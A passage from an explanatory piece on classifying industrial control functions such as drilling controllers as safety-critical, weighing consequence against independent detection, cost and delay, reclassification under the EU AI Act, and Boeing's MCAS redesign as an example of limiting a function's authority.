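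A workable rule could use a function's authority to decide when to review it, detection to decide whether it needs stricter treatment, and consequence to decide how strict. No regulator or standards body discussed here has adopted this combination, and nobody has tested whether different engineers would apply it consistently.

### Cost and delay

The choice of test has a large effect on cost. In an invented example, a platform has 150 control functions that could cause a major accident if nothing intervened, but only five lack independent detection. If strict development adds $300,000 to each function, classifying by consequence costs $45 million and classifying by detection costs $1.5 million. The company could spend the difference on more sensors, better maintenance or keeping people out of dangerous areas.

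Classifying too many control functions as safety functions could also make the classification less useful. Independent reviewers have limited time, and if most of the functions they receive are well-protected pressure loops, they may give less attention to the few that nothing else can check.

Strict rules can delay improvements too. Suppose 50 rigs each have 0.01 accidents a year with their present controller, and a new one developed in the ordinary way would halve that. Waiting three years for a stricter version would allow 50 × 0.005 × 3 = 0.75 more accidents. If the stricter version reduced the rate to 0.001 instead of 0.005, it would prevent 0.2 more accidents a year across the fleet, so it would take almost four years to make up for the delay. The wait is worthwhile if the controller stays in service for 20 years, but not if the company replaces it after three.

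This objection is weaker when a supplier only hopes that its new controller will be safer. A company can also avoid much of the delay by giving the new controller little authority at first and increasing it as evidence accumulates.

### Reclassifying a function already in use

A company should review a classification made at purchase if the control function later changes. Under the EU AI Act, a system put to a new, high-risk purpose must meet the high-risk requirements. But a controller can become more dangerous while its purpose stays the same, so the company should also review the classification when the controller gains authority, when the process moves closer to a limit, or when someone removes an instrument or operator that provided a check.

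If the review finds that a function has become critical, rebuilding it to high integrity may be impractical at that stage. The company can instead reduce what the function can do or restore an independent check. For the drilling controller, the company could widen the pressure margin, limit how far and how often the software may move the valve, or add separate flow meters that trigger an automatic response.

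Boeing redesigned MCAS, the automatic pitch-control software on the 737 MAX, before the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The new version compared the two angle-of-attack sensors and switched off if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. It could act only once each time the angle became too high, and it could no longer move the tail so far that the pilots could not control pitch with the control column alone.
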